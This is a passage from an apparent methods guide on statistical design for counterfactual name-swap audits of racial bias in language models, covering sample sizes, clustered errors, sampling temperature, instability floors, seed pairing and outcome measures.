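| 12 | 50 | 10 | 12,000 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 5 | 20 | 12,000 | 4.6 |
| 120 | 50 | 1 | 12,000 | 2.8 |

Under the normal approximation, the smallest gap the auditor can reliably detect with 12 cases and five names per group is 5.4 points, however many draws she takes. The true floor is nearer 5.7, because the approximation slightly understates it for samples this small. She also couldn't expect to pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, because her 90% interval would extend about 3 points on either side of the estimate. Spreading the same 12,000 calls over more cases and names would let her detect a gap half as large.

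If she analysed the 12,000 answers as independent, she would calculate a standard error of about 0.8 points instead of the correct 2.1. She would then report a significant difference about 44% of the time even if there were no true gap. The mistake would also make false reassurance more likely. With a margin of 4 points, a model whose true gap was exactly 4 points would pass her equivalence test about 26% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

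Errors of this size occur in practice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much of the variance in model evaluations comes from items, prompts, grading models and repeated calls. In applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. For a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three prompts and three grading models instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

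Messing studied average scores, where differences in item difficulty add to the uncertainty. Those differences cancel in a matched contrast, so random draws can account for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. An auditor can estimate that share by running a small pilot in which every case appears under every name, then putting the estimated variances into the formula.

### When cases and names are fixed

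The floor of 5.4 points applies if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about résumés and names in general. If she only wants to describe these 12 résumés and ten names, her choice of them adds no uncertainty, so the case and name terms drop out. Then the minimum detectable effect with 100 draws per prompt is 2.3 points, and more draws would lower it further.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the benchmark's own questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Experimental psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for analysing a sample of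 stimuli as if it were the whole set. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends this criticism to studies of prompting.

An auditor can use a fixed set of cases when the system will never handle any others, or when comparing two versions of a model on the same set. Fixed cases are also enough to prove that a disparity exists. If a gap recurs on one résumé, the model treats those names differently in at least that case, but finding no gap there is hardly any evidence about the next résumé. A broad sample of cases therefore matters more for a null result than for a positive one.

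An audit can rarely test every name a deployed model will meet, because there will be thousands, but it can often test every wording. As Vohra and Ravikiran put it, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." An employer that screens every applicant with one prompt can therefore test that prompt alone, but a vendor whose customers write their own prompts can't rely on testing just one.

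### The smallest p-value an audit can produce

Some audits have too few cases to reach significance, whatever the model does. In a *sign-flip test*, for example, the auditor calculates one gap per case, averaged over names and draws. If group membership made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to favour either group, so she tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average gap is at least as far from zero as the one she observed. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Even if all six gaps favour White names, reversing every sign gives an equally extreme average, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/64, or 0.031. With five cases it is at least 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

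Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the requirement. With six cases, even two comparisons are too many for a Bonferroni correction, which would demand a p-value below 0.025. For the 36 contrasts that Vohra and Ravikiran planned, this correction would require at least 11 cases. (They used a less strict one.)

The number of names also limits how small the p-value can be. If the auditor shuffles names between the groups instead of flipping signs, three names per group can be divided in only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four names per group and 0.008 with five. With one name per group, the auditor cannot distinguish a difference between groups from a difference between two names.

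The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance. Four that all favour the same group give a p-value of 0.125. An audit with so few discordant pairs can still be informative if the total number of pairs is large. Four discordant pairs in 20,000 independent ones would put the gap well below a tenth of a percentage point, which would pass any reasonable equivalence test, but four in 50 would be compatible with a gap of more than 15 percentage points.

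### Standard errors that match the design

The simplest safe analysis treats the K gaps, one per case, as the data. *Clustered standard errors* do much the same in a regression. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a "sliding scale". If the answers within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the standard error doesn't change. An auditor using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should resample whole clusters, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does.

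Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. By a formula from the survey statistician Kish, a correlation of ρ among the n observations in each cluster multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1). With 500 matched pairs per case and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so 6,000 pairs carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether the language of job advertisements affects how models rate candidates. They wrote 20 advertisements with words such as "competitive" and 20 with words such as "collaborative", and had six models score a male and a female candidate for each. Female candidates averaged 6.72 out of 10 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. The p-value of 0.00007 exaggerates the evidence because it was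 calculated as if the 120 scores per group were independent. There were only 20 advertisements of each kind, and anything odd about one could affect its scores from all six models. The effect may well be real, since the difference was significant in three of the models individually.

In counterfactual audits, clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that clustered intervals fail in small evaluations, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

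The other weakness is that clustering by case ignores the uncertainty from the choice of names. If one of the five Black-associated names happens to get worse results, it shifts the gap in every case in the same direction, so the spread of the gaps across cases doesn't reflect it. In the worked example with 100 draws, clustering by case would give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.1.

A *mixed-effects model* can include both sources. It treats cases and names as *random effects*, meaning samples from larger populations, and estimates a variance for each. The auditor has to let the gap vary between cases (a random slope), not only the overall score (a random intercept). Vohra and Ravikiran used random intercepts for applicant profiles and names. The profile intercepts account for some applicants being stronger than others, but not for a racial gap that varies between applicants.

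Mixed models can also be unreliable when there are few names. Every name belongs to one race, so differences between names are hard to separate from a difference between races. When Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 candidate slots to their hiring rankings, the mixed model attributed so much variance to names that the interval became five times wider, even though they had four times as much data. They switched to errors clustered by bundle, the set of four applications that the language model ranks together. This analysis ruled out a ranking penalty for Black-named applicants of more than 0.052 positions. That limit strictly applies only to the names they used, because it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing names.

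*Leave-one-out checks* show whether a single name or case is responsible for a result. The auditor drops each one in turn and recalculates the contrast. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, no removal changed a main contrast by more than 0.02 standard deviations. This offers limited reassurance because, with 12 profiles, removing one moves the average by only an eleventh of that profile's distance from it. A shift of 0.02 could therefore come from a profile whose gap was 0.22 standard deviations from the average, which is large compared with the average rating gap in hiring of 0.04.

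### What a name signals

Testing more names averages out the quirks of individual names, but not anything that all the names in a group share. If the Black-associated names in an audit also suggest lower incomes, using 500 of them instead of five won't weaken that association. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, found such associations in five surveys with more than 11,000 responses in total. Gaddis (2023), in *Signaling Class*, calls the problem severe for experiments on bias. However, *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) supports the use of such names with evidence from a large audit study.

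An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing names that differ in perceived race but are otherwise similar. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings of 26 other social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from this database. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, used a larger set of 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four races and two sexes.

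Gao and colleagues drew names at random from published lists for each of their pairs, which covered 6,006 real job postings. With that many postings, variation between cases adds almost nothing to the standard error. The uncertainty from names still depends on the number of names in the lists, not the number of pairs.

These ratings describe how people perceive names, and a model's associations with the same names may differ. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with explicit labels, African American dialect, and earlier conversations with users from each group. Three models gave medical, legal and salary advice in response to 14.8 million prompts, which came from only 482 cases: 185 descriptions of symptoms, 197 legal scenarios and 100 job profiles.

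The researchers also asked the models to infer each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users with an explicit "Black" label as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with Black-associated names, depending on the list. When it inferred that a user was Black, it suggested asking for about $1,240 more in salary than when it inferred that the user was White. The difference associated with the race that the cue was meant to signal was much smaller, about $240. A null result from names may therefore mean that the model seldom inferred the applicant's race from the name. That result could still be right for a system that receives only names, but it wouldn't cover one that also receives cover letters or details such as membership of a Black professional association.

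Different cues often led to opposite conclusions. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An audit using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time, and about the direction of the gender gap 22.6% of the time. But the majority isn't necessarily right, and some of these disagreements may involve gaps close to zero.

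Three separate name lists produced almost identical changes in the models' answers, with correlations of about 0.99. But Black and White names also produced changes that correlated at about 0.99, so most of the change probably came from giving the models any name. The agreement between lists is therefore not strong evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each separately.

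### Templates and wordings

Explicit labels avoid the problem of weak recognition but can distort the comparison. American writers often mention that a person is Black but not that a person is White, an asymmetry linguists call *markedness*, so "White president" sounds less natural than "Black president". In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that models disproportionately classified text with White labels as negative. They suspect, but haven't shown, that the unusual phrasing is responsible.

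An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), reports results for small models that are now old. Error rates for racial groups spanned about 21 points in Llama-2-13B but only 2 points in the newer Llama-3-8B, so the distortion may be weaker in current models. Where it persists, it can hide discrimination. If a model rates Black applicants 3 points lower and the phrase "White applicant" lowers White applicants' ratings by 3 points, the measured difference is zero. Adding templates with the same labels would only make that misleading estimate more precise.

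Ordinary differences in wording do average out. If the auditor uses W wordings for every case and name, the formula gains a term, (wording variance) / W, and the draw term is also divided by W. The wording variance measures how much the gap between groups changes with the wording. If the corresponding standard deviation is 2 points, the floor in the worked example rises from 5.4 to 7.8 points with one wording, but only to 5.9 with five. With one wording, she also cannot estimate this variance.

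An auditor should test every case under every name with each wording, or at least give both groups the same mix of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations against Black-named applicants when they reworded their instructions. Their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of rewording was about 0.01.

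In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much a bias score depends on the prompt. They gave eight models 200 stereotype statements in 401 templates that varied the task, the attributed perspective, the role assigned to the model, the tone and the wording. They simulated audits with 200 responses per model and compared the scores with the average over 360 of the templates, covering 18 conditions.

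| How the audit used its 200 responses | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 |
| Templates from 4 conditions | 6.28 |
| Templates from 9 conditions | 3.80 |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 |
| All 18 conditions, with balanced statements | 1.75 |

Broad sampling cut the error by more than 80% without extra resources, and careful balancing added little to random selection. The improvement may not be as large in a counterfactual audit. The scores here measure how often a model endorses stereotypes, whereas a counterfactual audit measures the difference between matched prompts. If a template raises every score, its effect counts as error here but would cancel out when matched prompts are compared. The templates also differ in much more than wording.

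In a separate test, Gan and colleagues asked whether models agreed with each statement, using five equivalent questions. Models changed their answer in 10.5% of cases when they received three different wordings, compared with 6.3% when they received the same wording three times. The 95% interval for the 4.25-point difference is 0.97 to 7.47 if every combination of model and statement is treated as independent, and 0.62 to 8.00 if the errors are clustered by statement. If both models and statements are treated as samples from larger populations, the interval is −2.38 to 11.06. The results therefore show that rewording affects the answers of these eight models, but not that it affects those of language models in general.

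## Setting the temperature and measuring the model's own instability

In Gan and colleagues' test, models changed their answers in 6.3% of cases even when the wording stayed the same. An auditor who sends each prompt once will mistake some of these random changes for effects of a name. Many auditors try to prevent this by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This removes most of the random variation, but it also changes the model's decisions, so it can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

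### How temperature changes a disparity

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the general version, which divides each score by the temperature T before converting it. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the formula reduces to

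P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where z is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". When z is zero, the two answers are equally likely. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at temperature 0 the software simply picks the token with the highest score, a method called *greedy decoding*. The answer is then "yes" whenever z is positive.

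Suppose a model decides whether to shortlist applicants, and a Black-associated name lowers z by 0.1. The resulting gap in percentage points depends on the temperature and on how strong the application was to begin with.

| Temperature | z falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | z falls from 0.05 to −0.05 | z falls from 3.0 to 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
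| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the first applicant's chance of being shortlisted falls from 55.0% to 52.5% when the name changes. At temperature 0, the model shortlists this applicant under either name, so an auditor would see no disparity. The second applicant's chance also falls by 2.5 points at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the name change turns a shortlisting into a rejection. The name has the same effect on the scores in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decision rule.

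Over many applications, these extremes can balance out. If z is spread evenly between −5 and 5, the name reverses the decision in 1% of cases at temperature 0, for a contrast of 1 point. At temperature 1 the average contrast is also about 1 point, but it is spread across all applicants. An audit of only 12 applications at temperature 0 has an 89% chance of including none that flip, and would then show identical treatment.

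With 1,000 cases, temperature 0 becomes an advantage. The auditor would find about ten discordant pairs, all against Black-named applicants, and a ten-to-zero split has a p-value of 0.002. At temperature 1, with one draw per prompt, she would find about 200 discordant pairs, nearly all due to random sampling. The standard error would be about 1.4 points, too large to detect a 1-point gap.

### When temperature 0 is the right setting

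Temperature 0 is the right choice if the deployed system also runs at temperature 0, because the audit then tests the rule applicants will face. Auditors often choose it for another reason, as when *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used greedy decoding so that differences would come from the added patient details "rather than sampling noise". Vohra and Ravikiran also ran their audit at temperature 0 and kept each model on a single serving system.

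Greedy decoding makes it easier to trace a changed answer to the cue, but a null result at temperature 0 is weak evidence about a deployed system that samples its answers. In the first column of the table, a firm that uses temperature 1 would shortlist 250 fewer Black applicants in 10,000, while an audit at temperature 0 would find no gap.

The same problem arises with *top-p*, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches 90%. Suppose changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 12% to 8%. With the first name, "no" has a probability of 88%, so both answers remain possible. With the second name, "no" reaches 92% on its own, so "yes" can never appear. Top-p has widened the gap from 4 points to 12, so the auditor should copy the deployed system's top-p as well as its temperature.

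Raising the temperature can make a disparity harder to detect. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases, and varied details such as the defendant's sex and the judge's age. They compared temperatures 0 and 1 in 12 models. At temperature 1, the models changed their sentences more often when a detail changed, but fewer details had a statistically significant effect.

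Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may mask bias, and elsewhere that it may reduce bias. Counting significant results can't distinguish these claims, because random answers increase the standard errors, so fewer gaps would reach significance even if every gap stayed the same size. Comparing the estimated gaps and their intervals at each temperature would show whether the gaps had shrunk.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

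Greedy decoding should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but on hosted models it often doesn't. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

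The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. A model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers used software that kept the order fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

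That software is slower. In the lab's own test, its improved version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, and the standard software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a program for running models. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. Commercial providers therefore have little reason to offer this feature, though auditors who run open models can turn it on.

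Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined how answers to requests sent one at a time change when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. Matched résumés usually share an opening, so if an auditor always sends the White-named version first, the server may process that opening afresh for the White-named applicant and reuse the calculations for the Black-named one. There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would favour either group, but sending the two versions in random order removes the concern.

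These rounding differences are tiny, so for a yes-or-no question they matter mainly when z is close to zero. A name can also reverse the decision at temperature 0 in those cases, so a single flipped pair is weak evidence that the name caused the flip. Young and Matthews's *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, allowed for this by running 500 unchanged cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0. Rounding also slightly changes the probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but ordinary sampling usually adds far more variation there.

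Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are harder to stabilise. The score z for the final answer depends on everything the model has written so far, so an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four models to fill in questionnaires as imaginary psychiatric patients. At the providers' default settings, about a third of the patients changed depression severity category between two draws of the same prompt.

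At temperature 0, the rate of such changes fell by 35.8 points for GPT-4o-mini. For GLM-4.7, the only model in the study that produced reasoning text, it fell by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.8 to a rise of 2.0. One model isn't enough to establish that reasoning was responsible, but an auditor can't assume that temperature 0 will steady a model's answers. Keough argues that the steadier answers from GPT-4o-mini reflect "a sampler being silenced" rather than a more settled judgement.

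Some services don't let users set the temperature. An auditor can still send each prompt repeatedly and estimate how often the answer is yes. Her results apply to that service's default settings on those dates. Żatuchin warns that providers can change how they run a model without changing its version number, so the auditor should alternate between groups throughout the audit. If she tested all the White names in the morning and all the Black names in the afternoon, a change at noon would look like a racial gap.

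### Measuring the instability floor

The *instability floor* is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is run again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it with FairMedAgent, a program that takes a language model through the treatment of an imaginary patient. The model assesses urgency, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes, and writes the documentation. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions along the way.

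They used 16 patient descriptions and ran each one ten times unchanged. Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, so the 16 patients and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

The floor varied widely by decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 2.5% for prescribing an opioid to 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The researchers had given the model no criteria for that last decision, so it may have interpreted an unclear question in different ways. All of the instability came from 21 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. In the other 75, all ten runs agreed.

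They repeated the test on five other models. Where they could, they also tried temperature 0 and *majority voting*, which takes the most common answer from several draws.

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 | Floor with five-draw voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Could not be set | Not measured |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Could not be set | 5.3% |
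| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, because the two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, are at opposite ends of the table. The models' default settings also differed, so some of the variation may come from the settings rather than the models. An auditor therefore can't use a floor measured on another model, or on the same model at another temperature.

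The four models tested at temperature 0 ran on the researchers' own computer, where no other users' requests could affect the batches. The researchers also tested a hosted model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its floor fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0, but its answers were still sometimes inconsistent.

A floor based on a few cases can be badly wrong. An earlier test with four patients put the main model's floor at 13.6% and suggested that two of the six decisions never changed. Even 16 patients may be too few. When the researchers put the patients in a random order and recalculated the floor from the first 4, 8, 12 and 16, they got 3.9%, 6.2%, 9.4% and 8.7%.

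Their first trial of the program shows how easily an auditor could mistake instability for bias. It used one draw for each of four patients, giving 24 decisions per comparison. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5. This check was flawed because the model had refused one of the prompts for the original patient, and the researchers had reworded it before trying again.

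### Why a flip rate inside the floor is not evidence of fairness

Auditors often compare the flip rate with the instability floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why equal rates don't establish that the name has no effect, for example when changing the name flips 9% of decisions and rerunning the same prompt also flips 9%.

Suppose that a model says yes with probability p under one name and q under another, and that each answer is an independent draw. The decisions differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the expected flip rate is

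p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Running the first prompt twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and running the second twice gives different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the two floors. Their average is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

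If p is 0.3 and q is 0.4, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the expected flip rate is 0.46. A gap of 10 percentage points, three times the gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, therefore raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor.

Even if the auditor knew the floor exactly, she would need about 19,500 pairs to detect that extra point with 80% power. With a *signed test* such as McNemar's, which takes account of which group gains, she would need about 350. In 100 pairs she would expect 28 in which only the second name gets a yes and 18 in which only the first does. The flip rate adds these numbers to get 46, most of which is noise. The signed test compares them, and the difference of 10 is the disparity she is looking for.

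Many auditors measure the floor for the reference group only, which can make the comparison worse. If the reference group's probability is 0.4, its floor is 0.48, which is higher than the flip rate of 0.46. The audit would then appear to show that changing the applicant's race has less effect than changing nothing, despite the 10-point gap between the groups. If the reference group's probability is 0.3, the same flip rate is 4 points above the floor.

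A signed test needs only one draw per prompt if there are enough independent cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a cue raised the probability of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, with starting probabilities taken from their main model. McNemar's exact test almost never detected the effect with 16 cases, the number in their own study, but detected it in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

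A signed test misses effects that cancel out. When the cue raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test was significant in only 5% of simulated audits with 300 cases, about what chance would produce. The flip rate was about 12% in both simulations, so it couldn't distinguish a consistent disadvantage from mixed effects. Identifying which individual cases are affected takes many draws. To detect a difference between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 in a single case, an auditor would need about 350 draws under each name.

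Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting every flip rate beside the floors for both groups, separately for each decision, and using a signed test to look for a disparity. The floor still helps prevent random changes from being reported as bias. But it covers only changes between runs of an identical prompt, and a harmless rewording may change more answers than a rerun does.

### Averaging draws or taking a vote

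Repeated draws reduce random variation, but what the auditor measures depends on how she combines them. Recording the share of "yes" answers, such as three of five, gives her a more precise estimate of the probability that a single draw is "yes". If she records only the majority answer, she is auditing a system that decides by majority vote instead of a single draw.

In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, voting over five draws cut the floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer. If the probability of a yes is 10%, a vote over five draws lowers the floor from 18% to under 2%. At a probability of 40%, it lowers the floor only from 48% to 43%, and at 50% it has no effect, however many draws the auditor takes.

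Voting also changes the disparity. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one group and 40% for the other, a majority vote over five draws produces a yes 16.3% and 31.7% of the time, so a 10-point gap grows to 15.4 points. With probabilities of 5% and 10%, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 0.7. Voting could therefore let an audit of a rare decision pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin, even though the deployed model takes one draw and has a 5-point gap. As the number of draws grows, the vote on a one-token answer approaches the result at temperature 0, which is yes whenever the probability is above 50%. Unless the deployed system also votes, the auditor should average the draws.

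The number of draws an auditor needs depends on the task. Żatuchin reanalysed studies of how often language models recommend brands and at first proposed fixed numbers of draws, but withdrew those numbers after finding that some of the results came from synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two draws per question were enough to tell 250 different questions apart reliably. But for five versions of one question about gifts, five draws gave a reliability of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0 to 0.52).

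A counterfactual audit is closer to the second situation, because its prompts are nearly identical. Żatuchin's rule is to run a pilot, divide the variance between repeated draws by the variance between prompts, and multiply by four. In the earlier worked example, the gap between groups had a standard deviation of 5 points across cases, and the draw variance was 0.2. Applying the rule to the gaps gives about 640 draws per group for each case. An auditor needs that many only to learn which cases have larger gaps, and can estimate the average gap with far fewer.

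### Pairing on the random seed

An auditor can also reduce random variation without changing the decision rule. Sampling software generates random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*. Two prompts with the same seed can receive the same random numbers, so neither applicant gets a luckier draw.

Suppose the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and says yes if it is below the model's probability of a yes, which is 0.3 for one name and 0.4 for another. If both names get the same random number, the answer is yes to both when the number is below 0.3 and no to both when it is above 0.4. The answers differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10% of the time, and the difference always favours the second name. With independent random numbers, the answers would differ 46% of the time, sometimes favouring the first name and sometimes the second.

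Pairing leaves the average gap at 10 points but removes most of the noise around it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that pairing lowers the variance of a difference by twice the covariance between the two answers. Here the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so the auditor would need about 70 pairs instead of 350.

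Software usually chooses each token from thousands of candidates. One common method adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that if this method picks a token and that token's odds relative to the others then rise, the method will pick it again with the same noise. This keeps paired answers from differing without a reason.

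Corvelo Benz and colleagues used pairing to compare different models on the same questions. Pairing cut the number of samples they needed by up to 75% when the models were similar, but gave no benefit when they were very different. It should work well in a counterfactual audit, because the audit uses one model and nearly identical prompts. For a one-token answer, an auditor who can see the model's probabilities can do even better by comparing them directly, without sampling.

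The benefit fades when the model writes a long answer. Once two responses differ by a word, they continue from different text, and the same random numbers no longer have the same effect. Young and Matthews found that pairing helped more with some models than others and did nothing for those with reasoning switched on. Some providers also ignore the seed. Even when a provider uses the seed, it controls only the sampling, so rounding can still differ between batches, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The auditor can check whether the same seed produces matching answers by sending the same prompt with it several times.

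She should also use different seeds for different cases. If seed 1 supplies the same random numbers for all 50 résumés, an unusual draw can affect many of them at once, and the errors won't average out as they would with independent draws.

Successful pairing also changes how to read the flip rate. The equation for the expected flip rate no longer applies, because it assumes independent draws. In the example, the paired flip rate is 10%, while the floor measured with different seeds is 45%. An auditor who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the name had far less effect than chance. The paired rate should instead be compared with the flip rate for identical prompts that share a seed, whose outputs should never differ if the seed works and the server is deterministic. Against that floor of zero, the 10% flip rate measures the whole disparity, and it would do so even if the name helped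 in half of the flipped cases and hurt in the other half.

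## Choosing an outcome measure and a comparison baseline

Suppose a model answers "yes" to shortlisting an applicant with probability 0.95 under one name and 0.85 under another. At temperature 0, the applicant is shortlisted under both names, so an audit that records only decisions finds no difference. At temperature 1, among 10,000 applicants like this one, about 1,000 fewer would be shortlisted under the second name than under the first.

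An audit's result depends on the outcome the auditor measures and the baseline she compares it with. The baseline matters because a model that reacts to a new name may react just as much to any other change in the prompt.

### What each measure can detect

Besides decisions, an auditor can compare probabilities directly or convert them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of P(yes) / P(no). She can also calculate a distance between the two sets of answer probabilities, P and Q. Two common distances are the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which uses the average of the two distributions, M:

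KL(P, Q) = Σ P(k) × log(P(k) / Q(k))

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The sum is over the possible answers k. With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

| Measure | 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.999 to 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at temperature 0 | Same | Same | Yes becomes no | Same |
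| Change in P(yes), in points | −10 | +10 | −10 | −0.2 |
| Change in log-odds | −1.21 | +1.21 | −0.40 | −1.10 |
| JSD | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| Chance that two sampled answers differ | 18.5% | 18.5% | 50.5% | 0.4% |

The first two columns have the same JSD, although the name hurts the applicant in one and helps in the other. The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the effect. Log-odds do, but they can exaggerate the harm. In the last column, log-odds fall almost as much as in the first, but only 20 applicants in 10,000 would lose their place.

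Changes too small to alter a decision are still worth measuring, because the same shift could get an applicant closer to the borderline rejected. But the main outcome should be the decision as the deployed system makes it, because an equivalence margin expressed as a number of lost places is defined in terms of those decisions.

An auditor can keep the direction of flips by counting each direction separately. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a positive switch rate, the share of original rejections that become acceptances, and a negative switch rate, the share of original acceptances that become rejections. These rates have different denominators. If a model shortlists 90 of 100 applicants under the first name, and under the second name five lose their place and five gain one, the negative rate is 5.6% and the positive rate is 50%. The contrast is zero, so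 the auditor should compare the counts rather than the rates.

### Ratings and rankings

Many systems produce a score or a ranking before anyone makes a decision. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) measures the average change in an applicant's score, the average number of places they move up or down the ranking, and how often they enter or leave the shortlist. A small fall in score may remove nobody from the shortlist if few applicants are near the cutoff, but many if scores are tightly bunched.

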